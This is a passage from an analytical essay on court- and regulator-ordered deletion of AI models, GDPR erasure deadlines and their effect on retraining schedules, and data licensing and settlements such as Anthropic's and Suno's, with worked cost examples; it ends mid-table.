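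A simple calculation shows how the remedy changes the incentive. Let G be the value that unlawful data adds to a model worth V in total, d the probability that a regulator catches the developer, and f the fine. The expected profit from using the data is

G − d · f

if the developer only risks a fine, and

G − d · (V + f)

if it also loses the model and cannot replace it. The second formula contains V because the developer loses the whole model, including the part of its value that came from lawful data. The following results assume that G is $50 million, V is $300 million, f is $20 million and d is 25%.

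| What happens if the regulator catches the developer | Expected profit from breaking the law |
|---|---|
| It pays the fine | $45 million |
| It pays the fine and gives up the $50 million gain | $32.5 million |
| It pays the fine and loses the model for good | −$30 million |
| It pays the fine and replaces the model with a lawful one for $60 million | $17.5 million |

Losing the whole model deters this developer, but losing only the gain does not, because the developer keeps that gain three times out of four. A developer that can afford to train a lawful replacement still gains overall, however, so deletion deters small developers more reliably than the rich ones its supporters have in mind. To deter both, a regulator would have to add a larger fine or make violations much more likely to be detected.

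In 2021, the Supreme Court ruled that the FTC could not use its power to seek injunctions to recover unlawful profits. Margot Kaminski, reviewing Wilf-Townsend's and Lee's articles for the online law journal Jotwell, suggests that the commissioners may have been developing model deletion as a replacement for that remedy. Wilf-Townsend thinks deletion is compatible with the ruling because it restricts future conduct and transfers no money.

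### When one document can condemn a model

The FTC's standard wording covers any model developed "in whole or in part" with unlawful data, so a single 500-word blog post would be enough to require deleting a whole model. Wilf-Townsend calls this a "no bad bytes" rule and argues that it can be grossly disproportionate. The complete works of Shakespeare come to about 1.2 million tokens, while OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion. If training on Shakespeare turned out to be unlawful, OpenAI would have to delete the entire model because of 0.000009% of its training data, even though the model would write code and translate documents just as well without Shakespeare.

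"Algorithmic disgorgement" is named after a well-established legal remedy in which a wrongdoer hands over the profit from a wrong. Wilf-Townsend objects that courts limit traditional disgorgement to the profit that the wrong produced, which is G in the calculation above. A developer that unknowingly used one unlawful blog post has a G of practically zero, yet with the same d, V and f its expected loss would be $80 million. It might check its data more carefully, but it cannot check every page of the web, and Wilf-Townsend fears that some useful models would never be built.

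Private lawsuits make this worse, because a claimant can threaten deletion to demand far more than the harm suffered. If a writer has a 1% chance of winning an order to destroy a $300 million model, the developer should be willing to pay up to $3 million to end the case, even if the writer lost only $100. Other claimants can then make the same threat. A large developer can fight or pay, as Anthropic did when it settled with a group of authors. A developer with one model and little cash faces a greater risk at trial but can offer less to settle.

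Wilf-Townsend does not want to abolish the remedy, and proposes that judges weigh it much as they weigh other permanent injunctions:

1. The judge estimates roughly how much of the model's value comes from the unlawful data. If it is most of the value, deletion is probably appropriate.
2. If it is less, the judge considers how blameworthy the developer was. Repeated, knowing violations favour deletion. Reasonable reliance on a supplier's assurances counts against it.
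3. The judge compares the harm the claimant would suffer if the model stayed in use with the harm that deletion would do to the developer. The interests of the public and of businesses that depend on the model also count.
4. The judge looks for a narrower remedy, such as an output filter, further fine-tuning, machine unlearning, or a fee each time the model reproduces a protected work.

The third step borrows from disputes over buildings that extend slightly onto a neighbour's land. If the builder made an honest mistake and removal would be very expensive, courts often let the building stand and make the builder pay for the strip of land.

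Kaminski objects that the test would bring back the valuation problems that deletion was supposed to avoid. Wilf-Townsend expects a rough estimate to suffice in many cases, because it will be obvious that the unlawful data accounts for either very little of the model's value or nearly all of it. The difficult cases fall in between, such as a general model that a company has fine-tuned on a small but valuable set of unlawful documents.

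The test would probably protect large general-purpose developers better than small specialised ones. Suppose two developers unlawfully copy the same 100,000 documents. A start-up that trained on 200,000 documents in total got half its data unlawfully and could easily lose its model at the first step. For a developer that trained on 10 billion documents, the share is 0.001%, and a judge would look for a milder remedy. The second step could partly offset this advantage, since Wilf-Townsend's examples of repeated violations are Facebook and Amazon. Class actions could also partly offset it, because they combine many people's small claims, so the unlawful share of a large dataset adds up.

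Deletion orders may achieve little for open-weight models. Wilf-Townsend notes that an order against Meta over its Llama models would not bind the many people and companies that already have copies. The order could stop Meta from using and distributing the models, but the claimant's data would remain in circulation.

### Unlawful data and harmful use

Lee distinguishes two kinds of deletion order, and Kaminski finds the distinction convincing. A data-based order targets a model because of how the developer obtained its training data, whatever the model does. A use-based order targets a model because it causes harm, even if all its training data was lawful. Lee compares use-based orders to product recalls, which do not require the manufacturer to have done anything wrong. However, recalls range from a warning label or a small repair to a halt in production with refunds, whereas a deletion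 order has no intermediate options.

The Rite Aid case mixed the two. The FTC objected to how the company had used face recognition, including false matches that led staff to stop and search innocent customers. But the order targeted models built from the photos and videos collected in the process. In Lee's view, the order did little to address the main problem, which was how Rite Aid chose to use the system and how its employees treated people.

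A data-based order can also penalize the wrong company. If a supplier collects data unlawfully but assures a developer that it was collected lawfully, the developer loses its model while the supplier is unaffected. An order against a widely used foundation model could also harm hundreds of small firms that built products on it and had no part in the violation, and push them towards whichever large developers still offered one.

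Use-based orders raise a similar problem. One foundation model can power both a hiring tool that discriminates against women and a harmless program that summarises emails, and deleting the model would remove both. A specialised model has no harmless uses to weigh against the harmful one. Lee's example of a model that might deserve deletion is Amazon's experimental tool for screening job applicants, which marked down CVs containing the word "women's" and which Amazon abandoned voluntarily. If judges and regulators follow this reasoning, specialised developers will be easier targets for use-based orders as well as data-based ones.

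### The FTC's change of course in 2026

In the United States, the FTC now seems less likely to order a developer to destroy a model. Commissioner Mark Meador said at a conference on 30 March 2026 that deletions of data and algorithms "are viewed as the more extreme measures", as Hughes and Whitford (2026) report in *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies*. He added that all options remained available. On the same day, the FTC announced a settlement with the dating service OkCupid and its parent company, Match Group, that required neither payment nor deletion. A $10 million settlement with Disney over children's privacy did not require deletion either.

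The OkCupid case began in 2014, when the founder of Clarifai, a young AI company, asked OkCupid for data. OkCupid's founders, who had invested in Clarifai, handed over nearly three million user photos, along with location and demographic data. They did not tell the users, and sharing the data violated OkCupid's privacy policy. Clarifai used the photos to train face recognition models.

Clarifai nevertheless deleted the photos and the models trained on them, although the FTC had not accused it of wrongdoing. It certified the deletion to the agency on 7 April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos*. Publicity and pressure from a member of Congress may have been enough to prompt the deletion, or Clarifai may have had little left to lose. It did not say how long it had used the models, but a face recognition model based on photos from 2014 probably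 had little commercial value twelve years later, in which case Clarifai had already gained most of the benefit.

That delay weakens the remedy in general, because AI models become outdated within a few years or less and investigations can take longer. The New York Times reported on the OkCupid photos in 2019, seven years before the settlement. A developer that expects to replace its model before a case ends can largely discount the threat, especially if it releases new models often. The threat is more serious for a small developer that relies on one model for years.

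Developers still risk deletion orders under a more lenient FTC, because a future commission could return to the earlier policy, private claimants can still ask courts for deletion, and foreign regulators can still order it. But a larger share of the risk then comes from lawsuits, where the claimant may be a competitor.

### Thomson Reuters against Ross

Ross Intelligence was a start-up that competed with Westlaw, the legal database owned by Thomson Reuters. It built an AI search engine that answered legal questions with passages from court opinions. The opinions are free to use, but Thomson Reuters holds the copyright in the headnotes that Westlaw adds, which are short summaries of the points of law in each opinion.

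Thomson Reuters sued Ross for copyright infringement, so the case did not concern privacy or the right to erasure. A contractor for Ross had used Westlaw headnotes to write legal questions for about 25,000 training memos, each containing one question and several passages from opinions. On 29 September 2026, the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for Thomson Reuters in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* (Montgomery-Reeves, 2026). It held that the headnotes were original enough for copyright protection and that copying them was not fair use, the exception in US law that permits some unlicensed copying. One important reason for rejecting fair use was that Ross meant to compete directly with Westlaw and used the headnotes for a very similar purpose.

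The appeals court ordered neither damages nor the deletion of Ross's model, because the case reached it before the trial court had finished and the appeal covered only originality and fair use. Deletion would hardly matter now, since Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that Ross is defunct. The case, which began in 2020, shows that a start-up can disappear while a data claim is pending, long before a court considers whether its model should be destroyed.

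The case also shows that the result can depend heavily on which share a judge measures. Ross said it had used only about 25,000 of 28 million headnotes, or 0.09%, according to Law360. But Wilf-Townsend's test considers the headnotes' share of Ross's own training data. The trial court found that Ross had infringed 2,243 headnotes. If each was used for one memo, they account for about 9% of the memos. If Ross used 25,000 headnotes in the same way, they account for nearly all of the memos.

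Wilf-Townsend expects private parties to bargain around a deletion order, with the developer paying the claimant to let the model survive. This works if the claimant mainly wants money, but a competitor may prefer that the developer close. Suppose an established company earns $100 million a year alone, or $60 million if it shares the market with a start-up that earns $20 million. As the claimant, the established company gains $40 million a year if the start-up closes. The start-up can offer at most $20 million a year, so they will not reach a deal.

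Thomson Reuters told the court that it had refused Ross a licence, according to Stevens & Lee's *Third Circuit Poised to Decide Whether Training an AI Model on Copyrighted*. Thomson Reuters also used the headnotes to train its own AI search tool. Refusing a rival a licence can still be a legitimate way to protect an investment, and Thomson Reuters argued that Ross could have built its product from the court opinions alone. The ruling does not show that Thomson Reuters sued to eliminate a competitor.

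It is uncertain how far the decision extends to other developers. It was the first by a US appeals court on whether AI training can be fair use, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win*, but Ross's system only retrieved existing passages and did not generate text. The advocacy group Authors Alliance argues in *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) that the court misjudged both the headnotes' originality and fair use. If other courts follow the decision, start-ups that train on an established company's material to enter that company's market will face the most legal risk. A general-purpose developer that uses the same material for a different purpose would have a stronger defence.

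## How deletion duties affect how often models are retrained

Orders to destroy a model are rare, but developers receive erasure requests all year. If the law required them to remove each person's data from the model itself, they would collect the requests and fulfill them together in the next training run. The cost would depend mainly on how soon they were going to train a new model anyway.

### How long to collect requests

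Suppose a training run costs F and λ requests arrive per year. Each waiting request costs the developer c per year, for example in complaints, legal risk and the upkeep of a temporary output filter. A developer that retrains every T years spends F/T a year on training. Between two runs it receives λT requests, which wait T/2 years on average, so waiting costs it cλT/2 a year:

cost per year = F/T + cλT/2

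A longer interval reduces the first term and increases the second. The total is lowest where the two are equal, at

T* = √(2F/(cλ))

Developers have reason to wait longer between retraining runs when each run is expensive, and to retrain sooner when deletion requests are frequent or waiting is costly. The best interval varies with the square root of each factor, so four times as many requests only halve it.

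If a retraining run costs $100 million, a developer receives 10,000 deletion requests a year, and each waiting request costs it $1,000 a year, the developer minimizes its costs by retraining about every four and a half years. Retraining every year would be worthwhile only if each waiting request cost $20,000 a year, and retraining every three months only at $320,000. The actual cost of a waiting request is probably close to zero as long as developers can comply by excluding the data from future training.

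Batching can also favour large developers. At the retraining interval that minimises total cost, that cost is √(2Fcλ) a year, so a developer whose runs cost 100 times as much as a rival's pays only 10 times as much for deletion if both receive the same number of requests. This advantage disappears if the larger developer also receives 100 times as many requests, because its deletion costs are then 100 times as high.

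### What a legal deadline adds

A law could set the interval instead of leaving it to the developer. Let D be the deadline for removing data from the model, and T0 the interval at which the developer would retrain without any deletion duty. If D is longer than T0, the duty adds almost nothing, because staff delete the data from the dataset and the next planned run does the rest. If D is shorter, the extra cost per year is

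F · (1/D − 1/T0)

The table shows this cost for F = $100 million.

| Deadline | Retrains every 4 months anyway | Retrains every year anyway | Retrains every 2 years anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | $900 million | $1,100 million | $1,150 million |
| 3 months | $100 million | $300 million | $350 million |
| 6 months | none | $100 million | $150 million |
| 1 year | none | none | $50 million |

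Under a three-month deadline, the GDPR's extended time limit, a developer that retrains yearly would need four runs a year instead of one, quadrupling its spending on runs. A developer that retrains every four months would go from three runs to four, raising its spending by a third. For models of the same size, the slower developer's extra spending would be three times the faster one's. A strict deadline therefore helps developers that already replace their models quickly and hurts those that train one good model and hope to sell it for years. At the frontier, the faster developers are likely to be the richest ones, since three large runs a year are expensive.

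The formula overstates the cost in that a developer can also use the extra runs to add newer data and better methods. But it leaves out how long a run takes, which raises the cost. A request that arrives just after the developer has finalized its dataset must wait a full interval for the next run to start, and then for that run to finish. If a run takes two months and the deadline is three, the developer has to start a new run every month and always have two under way. For the developer that would otherwise retrain once a year, this raises the extra cost from $300 million to $1.1 billion.

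If a training run takes as long as the deletion deadline allows, spending more money no longer helps a developer comply. According to *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, outsiders usually estimate that the largest runs take three to four months. Epoch AI found that training times for frontier language models have grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020. Developers might therefore be unable to meet a strict three-month deadline for the largest models but able to meet it for a small model that trains in two weeks. In that case the rule would burden the biggest developers most, unless regulators excused them.

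### How often developers train a new base model

Developers release new models much more often than they retrain from scratch. Many releases share a base model, the product of pre-training, and differ only in the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that follow. Pre-training data can persist in every release built on that base model. T0 is therefore the time between base models, and estimating it from release dates would make it too short.

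Epoch AI's list of leading models includes seven from OpenAI between 16 April 2025 and 5 March 2026, or about one every eight weeks. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists eight versions of Claude Opus from May 2025 to September 2026, about one every ten weeks. (The dates of the newer versions assume that Anthropic sets the earliest retirement date one year after release, as it seems to do.)

Base models are harder to count because developers rarely disclose which releases share one. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist (Pachocki, 2026), includes data on how well the company's base models predict unseen text. The data cover 13 models since GPT-3.5 in 2022 (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*). Even if each had its own base, that would be only about one new base every four months.

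Some AI models probably shared a base model. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and o3 predicted text about equally well, although o3 scored 149 on a measure of general capability and GPT-4o scored only 127. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. OpenAI released o3 almost a year after GPT-4o, so it made a large improvement in that time without a better base model.

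The pace has since picked up. Cotra and colleagues calculate that OpenAI's prediction error has fallen about seven times faster since February 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. gw argues that OpenAI went two years without successfully scaling up pre-training before a new base model arrived around March 2026, and guesses that the next one followed five or six months later. This is an outsider's reconstruction, and OpenAI may have trained other base models in between.

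These differences greatly change the estimated cost of a deadline. With F = $100 million and a three-month deadline, a developer that appears to retrain every eight weeks would seem to face no extra cost. If it actually trains a new base model every six months, it would pay an extra $200 million a year. If it trains one every two years, it would pay an extra $350 million a year.

### How long old versions stay in service

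Training a new base model doesn't complete the deletion if customers can still use the old one. Developers usually keep old versions running for a year or more, mainly for businesses that have built software around them.

| Developer | Model version | Released or dated | Retirement | Time in service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini 1.5 Pro, first version | May 2024 | May 2025 | 12 months |
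| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash | February 2025 | June 2026 | 16 months |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | August 2026 | 12 months |
| Anthropic | Claude Haiku 3 | March 2024 | April 2026 | 25 months |
| OpenAI | GPT-5 | August 2025 | December 2026 | 16 months |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o, August 2024 version | August 2024 | January 2027 | 29 months |

The dates come from the retirement schedules that Google, Anthropic and OpenAI publish for business customers. Consumers often lose access sooner. OpenAI removed GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT in March 2026, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, but will let businesses use it until April 2027.

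If someone whose data was used to train the August 2024 version of GPT-4o had asked for erasure that month, OpenAI could have left the data out of every later model and still offered the old one for 29 months. To meet a three-month deadline, a developer would also have to retire old versions early. Anthropic gives customers at least 60 days' notice before retiring a model. OpenAI normally gives at least six months for its main models, but reserves the right to move faster for safety or compliance reasons. Part of the burden would then fall on customers, who would have less time to test a replacement.

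Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of retired models long term and hopes to make past models available again. If a court decided that the weights contain personal data, that commitment could conflict with the right to erasure.

Nothing in these schedules suggests that deletion duties determine how often models are replaced. Anthropic says it retires models to free capacity for new ones, and OpenAI links retirements to the launch of safer and more capable models. Neither mentions erasure requests as a reason, and none of the three companies sets earlier dates for European customers. Models also stay in service many times longer than the GDPR allows for responding to a request. Companies might not disclose legal reasons, but competition and the need for computing capacity adequately explain the schedules.

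### Why developers retrain anyway

Models lose value as methods and hardware improve and the world changes. Epoch AI estimates that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given level of performance to about a third each year, with a plausible range from a half to a sixth. Hardware also delivers about 1.35 times as much computing per dollar each year. At these rates, a developer could match a $100 million model a year later for about $25 million. Replacing an old model would therefore be cheaper than repeating its original training run, but the replacement would behave differently, and customers would have to repeat their testing.

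Much less is known about how fast the training data itself loses value. *The Role of Data for AI Startup Growth* (Bessen, Impink and colleagues, 2021) describes a trade-off between the quantity, quality, breadth and recency of data. Earlier research it reviews found that recent data is particularly important for product search, and that adding more of the same kind of data brings diminishing returns. The paper gives no rate of decay, which must vary widely, since textbooks stay useful far longer than search logs.

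The batching formula can include ageing. Suppose that a model earns v dollars less per year for each year of its age. Ageing then costs vT/2 a year on average, and the best interval becomes

T* = √(2F/(cλ + v))

A large developer with F = $100 million and v = $1 billion would retrain every 163 days if it received no deletion requests. Adding 10,000 requests a year at $1,000 each would shorten this to 162 days. For a small developer in a slow-moving market, with F and v both $1 million, the same requests would shorten the interval from 17 months to five and raise yearly spending on runs from $0.7 million to $2.3 million.

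These inputs are all invented, but they show where a deletion duty could change how often developers retrain. Strong competition forces a frontier developer to retrain so often that deletion requests hardly affect its schedule. Requests could have more effect on a developer whose model goes out of date slowly, if regulators penalise delays in meeting them.

### Open-weight copies

An erasure request, like a deletion order, may never affect the copies of an open-weight model that other people already hold, even if the developer fully retrains the model every month. The developer can publish a cleaned version and ask users to switch, but each user decides whether and when to do so.

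The developer can at least contact people who download the model. Swiss AI, the initiative behind the open-weight model Apertus, requires them to provide an email address and accept a use policy, and it can use the address to announce updates. But the Apache 2.0 licence allows anyone to pass the weights on, so some users may never see the announcement. People also keep downloading older versions for a while. In July 2026, the download page for Swiss AI's *Apertus 70B 2509*, a model from September 2025, still showed 528 downloads in the past month.

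### How Apertus handles opt-outs and deletion requests

The Swiss universities ETH Zurich and EPFL and the national supercomputing centre CSCS developed Apertus. They publish its training data and code as well as its weights, so outsiders can check how they treat opt-outs. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes the method for version 1.0, which has models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters.

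Websites can use a file called robots.txt to tell automated programs which pages they may collect. Developers that respect the file usually apply the rules in force when they collected a page. Hernández-Cano and colleagues instead applied the rules as of January 2025 to everything collected since 2013. They checked the million English-language sites and the million non-English sites that contributed the most text, and removed the content of any site that blocked AI crawlers. This removed about 8% of their English tokens and 4% of their non-English tokens. If a site's file was unavailable, they kept its text.

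They also replaced email addresses, IP addresses and bank account numbers with markers. This filter would miss a name or a description of someone's illness. To make word-for-word memorisation less likely, they excluded about 2% of tokens from the prediction task during training, so the model never learned to predict those tokens in those passages.

Version 1.5, released in July 2026, used the same personal data filter and opt-out list, according to the Swiss National AI Institute's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026). The list was by then 18 months old, so the retroactive removal would not cover the earlier pages of a site that first blocked AI crawlers in mid-2025.

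The makers of Apertus first planned to handle individual deletion requests with an output filter. The use policy for version 1.0, quoted in the open-source forum discussion *Apertus: Swiss Open Source LLM*, promised a regularly provided file of hash values, which are short codes computed from text. A filter can compare the codes of the model's output with those in the file, so the file does not have to show anyone's name. This protects the names only partly, because with an ordinary hash anyone can compute the code for a name they suspect and check whether it is in the file.

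Swiss AI strongly advised users to download and apply the output filter every six months. But in July 2026, ten months after the release, the page still read "Currently no output filter is provided."

Swiss AI changed its plan with version 1.5. The download page for the smaller model, *Apertus v1.5 8B*, still offers no output filter. Instead, Swiss AI aims to handle deletion requests by updating its training data filters and releasing new weights at least twice a year, and it advises users to switch to the new weights every six months. This is the clearest case of a developer tying its release schedule to deletion requests, though Swiss AI also wants to improve the models. The schedule is ambitious, since versions 1.0 and 1.5 came out ten months apart.

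Developers can release new weights without retraining a model from scratch. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) reports that the team started from the finished weights of version 1.0 and continued pre-training on 4 trillion tokens for the smaller model and 2 trillion for the larger one. If a person's data had influenced version 1.0, filtering it out of the new tokens would not remove that influence, though further training might weaken it. If future releases follow the same method, Apertus users will be able to have their data excluded from future training, but not removed from the model.

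A public project would choose continued pre-training because it costs less than full retraining. Xu, Turki and colleagues estimate that continued pre-training took about 2 million GPU-hours and 1.1 gigawatt-hours of electricity, compared with 5 gigawatt-hours for training version 1.0 from scratch. If each chip drew the same power in both runs, the original run took about 9 million GPU-hours. At $2 per GPU-hour, two updates a year would cost $8 million with continued pre-training and $36 million with full retraining, not counting fine-tuning and tests.

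Deadlines would also be hard to meet for a project that shares a computer. The larger model needed about 36 days of running time for continued pre-training alone, which is longer than the GDPR's basic one-month limit. For about two weeks, the Apertus team could train only at night and on weekends because another project needed the whole supercomputer during the day.

### What this asks of small developers

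A small firm that builds on Apertus avoids the cost of pre-training but takes on part of the deletion work. The use policy for version 1.0 makes each user an "independent controller" of any personal data it processes, so the firm has its own duties under data protection law. If it follows Swiss AI's advice, it replaces the weights every six months, repeats any fine-tuning and tests its product again. If each update costs $50,000, a firm with $1 million in annual revenue spends 10% of it on updates, while a firm with $100 million spends 0.1%.

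A firm that only wants weights with less personal data also has to accept whatever else changed in the new version. When version 1.5 came out, users had to install modified versions of the usual software to run it. Xu, Turki and colleagues report that the new models sometimes name another company as their developer, which version 1.0 did not do, and that they perform worse on one multilingual test.

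Customers of a commercial model service also have to migrate, but usually after a year or more, and the provider handles deletion from the model. If regulators expected every user of an open-weight model to install each update, small firms would have a reason to choose a hosted model instead, which would probably shift business towards the large developers. So far, Swiss AI only advises its users to update. A firm can keep the old weights and avoid the cost of updating, but it then bears the legal risk if those weights reveal someone's data.

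## Licensed data and companies' own user data

Besides retraining or unlearning after a removal demand, a developer can try to avoid such demands by training on data it has clear permission to use. It can license data from whoever holds the rights, or ask its own users for permission to use theirs. Both options become more attractive as removal becomes more expensive, but developers do not have equal access to them.

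### When a licence is worth its price

Suppose a developer can either use a dataset without permission or pay for a licence. L is the price of the licence, p the probability that someone successfully challenges the unlicensed use, C the cost of removing the data from the model, and S the legal loss, such as damages and lawyers' fees. The licence saves money if

L < p · (C + S)

If a developer faces a 10% risk of incurring $30 million in removal costs and $70 million in legal losses, it should pay up to $10 million for a license that avoids that risk. If a stricter law raised the removal cost to $80 million, it should pay up to $15 million. A seller that knows this can charge more, so part of the cost of a deletion duty becomes income for rights holders.

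A small developer cannot lose more than it owns. Suppose a start-up worth $10 million faces the same 10% risk and the same $70 million legal loss. Losing the case would bankrupt it, but its owners would lose only $10 million, so the licence is worth at most $1 million to them. If the seller charges every developer $5 million, the large developer buys the licence and the start-up either takes the risk or does without the data. Taking the risk may drive away customers and lenders, who would also lose out if the start-up failed.

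A licence does not remove all the risk. If q is the probability that the developer has to remove the data despite the licence, the condition becomes

L < (p − q) · C + p · S

With q at 5%, the large developer in the first example should pay no more than $8.5 million. It should leave the data out if the data is worth less to it than the combined cost of the licence and the remaining risk.

### What a licence leaves open

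A newspaper that licenses the copyright in its articles to a developer cannot waive the privacy rights of the people it writes about, so those people can still send the developer erasure requests. The GDPR's exception for freedom of expression may protect the newspaper's archive without protecting a model trained on it. A licence can also lead to requests that a web scraper would never receive, because a publisher that erases someone's data must usually notify its licensees but often doesn't know who scraped its site.

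Consent creates a similar problem, because people can withdraw it at any time and then request erasure, although training done before the withdrawal remains lawful. Music Business Worldwide's *Suno launches v6 AI music models* (2026) reports that users of Suno, a song generator, grant the company a "perpetual, irrevocable" licence over what they submit and generate, including for improving its models. That licence may settle the copyright question, but it cannot remove a European user's right to withdraw consent or request erasure.

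The parties also have to agree on what happens to the model when the licence ends. Suppose the contract requires the developer to withdraw the model after three years, and replacing it would cost $30 million. The seller could then demand almost $30 million for a renewal, even if the original licence cost $8 million. A developer that replaces its models every year faces less risk, because the old model will be worth little by then. A developer could also reduce this risk by keeping the licensed data in a removable block, as FlexOlmo does.

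### The Anthropic settlement

The largest copyright settlement over AI training required Anthropic to destroy files but not its models. Three authors sued the company in 2024 over books it had downloaded from two pirate libraries, Library Genesis and Pirate Library Mirror. In 2025, Judge William Alsup found that training on copyrighted books was not illegal, but that Anthropic had wrongfully acquired millions of them from pirate sites, according to ABC News' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026).

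Anthropic then settled for $1.5 billion. The *Class Action Settlement Agreement* (2025) gives it 30 days from final judgment to destroy the downloaded files and every copy made from them, except where the law requires it to preserve them. Anthropic can keep the books it scanned, and the destruction clause does not cover models. Anthropic also declared that it had not trained any commercially released language model on any part of the two pirate collections, but ABC News describes the pirated books as training material for Claude. If the declaration is accurate, Anthropic had no commercial model to withdraw, though it may have used the books in research models.

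The settlement gave Anthropic no licence for future training, according to Lieff Cabraser's *Landmark Agreement with Anthropic Submitted for Court Approval* (2025), a summary by one of the authors' law firms. The authors gave up only claims about Anthropic's conduct up to 25 August 2025, and they can still sue over what its models produce.

The US District Court for the Northern District of California approved the settlement on 20 July 2026. Its *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) puts the payment at about $3,000 per book before fees, four times the usual statutory minimum of $750. By April 2026, rights holders had claimed 440,490 of the 482,460 books. Statutory damages for all 482,460 would have cost Anthropic about $360 million at the minimum and about $72 billion at the legal maximum of $150,000 per book. This wide range makes it hard for a developer to estimate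 S in advance.

The settlement equalled a third of the revenue Anthropic had projected for 2025. By the third quarter of 2026, the company was earning that amount about every eight days. The agreement let Anthropic pay in four instalments over up to two years, with the later ones due sooner if it raised at least $5 billion. The same sum was 19 times MiniMax's 2025 revenue.

None of this concerned privacy. A person described in one of the books has no claim to the money unless they own the copyright, and the settlement does not change their right to request erasure.

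### The music companies' agreements

In its November 2025 settlement with Warner Music Group, which ended Warner's copyright lawsuit, Suno agreed to launch licensed models and retire its existing ones (The Next Web, *Suno launches AI music models trained on licensed Warner and BMG catalogue*). It launched the new generation, v6, on 9 September 2026 and said it would retire the older models. Suno's chief product officer, Jack Brody, said the company had trained v6 "entirely from scratch" on different data, according to Music Business Worldwide.

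Suno therefore did what a model deletion order could force a developer to do, but on much easier terms. It had about ten months to build a replacement and could keep selling the old models in the meantime. Retiring a model also does not necessarily mean destroying its weights.

The new models may retain some of the old models' value. Suno makes two versions of each song and learns from which one the user prefers. It says it trained v6 partly on this preference data, not on audio that users uploaded. If older models produced the songs that users compared, v6 may have benefited from them without containing any unlicensed recordings.

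A licence from one company also does not protect a developer from lawsuits by others. Brody said that v6 contains no data from Universal or Sony, but both sued over it within days. They argue that Suno found a roundabout way to train on unlicensed music (Campbell, 2026, *Sony Music and UMG say Suno's new models still violates their copyright*). Outsiders have little basis for judging the dispute, because Suno has not disclosed which catalogues it used or how much music they contain.

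Suno had already lost a copyright case in Munich to GEMA, a German organisation that manages composers' rights. The publisher Round Hill Music is seeking damages that it says could reach $1 billion or more. In a separate proposed class action, musicians accuse Suno of exploiting their names and likenesses without consent. That claim is closer to a privacy dispute, and a label's licence for recordings might not resolve it.

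Udio, a rival song generator, kept its existing product for longer. When Universal and Udio settled in October 2025, they agreed that the product would remain available until a licensed service replaced it, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Universal Music settles Udio lawsuit, strikes deal for licensed AI music platform*. In the meantime, Udio would filter its output, add digital fingerprints to songs and keep them inside its platform. Warner settled a month later and licensed its recordings and publishing rights, as Music Business Worldwide's *WMG settles Udio lawsuit* (2025) reports. Sony is still suing Udio over 30,000 songs for $4.5 billion, the legal maximum of $150,000 per song.

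### Who can pay for a licence

The form of payment matters as much as the price. Suno shares revenue with its partners but has not said how much. A revenue share burdens large and small developers equally, whereas a flat fee favours large ones because it is a fixed cost.

Most of the prices that have become public are flat fees or totals for a whole contract:

- OpenAI's 2024 agreement with News Corp, which owns the Wall Street Journal, was reportedly worth more than $250 million over five years. At $50 million a year, it would have taken 63% of MiniMax's 2025 revenue and about 1% of Anthropic's.
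- Reddit disclosed in 2024 that it had signed data licences worth $203 million in total, running for two to three years.
- HarperCollins offered authors a three-year licence in 2024 at $5,000 per book, with half going to the author. A collection of 1,000 books would cost $5 million.

At HarperCollins's price, the 482,460 books in the Anthropic settlement would have cost $2.4 billion to license, more than Anthropic paid for pirating them. A bulk buyer could probably negotiate a discount, and the settlement gave Anthropic no future rights. But the comparison suggests that licensing can cost more than even a record settlement. Buying and scanning printed books would cost far less than either. At $30 per book, the whole list would cost about $14 million. Alsup's ruling favours that route, but other courts may not.

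Exclusive licences would put small developers at a further disadvantage, because a large developer could buy the only permission available. Warner's agreements were not exclusive, since it licensed both Suno and Udio. Abbott and Marar, in *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry?*, argue that data owners have good reason to sell to large and small firms alike. But a seller can still choose its customers, as Universal did when it licensed Udio while suing Suno.

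Collective licences can reduce negotiation costs. If a developer needs music from 1,000 rights holders and spends $5,000 on lawyers for each contract, it pays $5 million in legal fees alone. An organisation that represents all the rights holders can offer a single contract instead. In 2024, GEMA proposed a licence for music generators that would cost 30% of their net income. This charge would rise with a developer's income, but a high minimum fee would put small developers at a disadvantage again. Udio has signed with Merlin, which negotiates for independent labels. These licences cover copyright, and the developer still has to handle erasure requests.

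Indemnities, which are promises to cover someone else's legal losses, mostly help small firms that do not train models. Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic offer some business customers protection against copyright claims. A small developer can make the same promise, but it is worth only as much as the developer could pay, which gives cautious customers another reason to prefer a large developer. A data supplier's indemnity is likewise limited by what the supplier could pay, and the money would not quickly replace a model that the developer had lost.

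### Paying users to leave their data in a model

A company can also pay its users not to delete their data, as Ding and colleagues proposed for federated learning. In *The Price of Ignorance*, Han, Feng and colleagues (2026) asked how well payment would work if the company did not know how much each user valued privacy.

They propose a rising price offer. The company announces a low price per unit of data, and each user decides how much to leave in the model. The company then raises the price in small steps until it has as much data as it wants. In the basic version, a user who deletes x units gains λ · ln(x + 1), where λ measures how much that person values privacy. At price B, the user deletes data until the last unit of privacy is worth exactly B, so

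x = λ/B − 1

Each simulated user has 6,000 units, and the company does not have to ask users for their λ. At a price of 0.01, a user with λ = 10 deletes 999 units and sells the rest, while a user with λ = 30 deletes 2,999.

Han and colleagues compared seven mechanisms by the total benefit to the company and its users. The table shows the results when all users know they can delete their data.

| Mechanism | Total benefit |
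|---|---|
| Rising price; users know only their own preferences | 1,988 |
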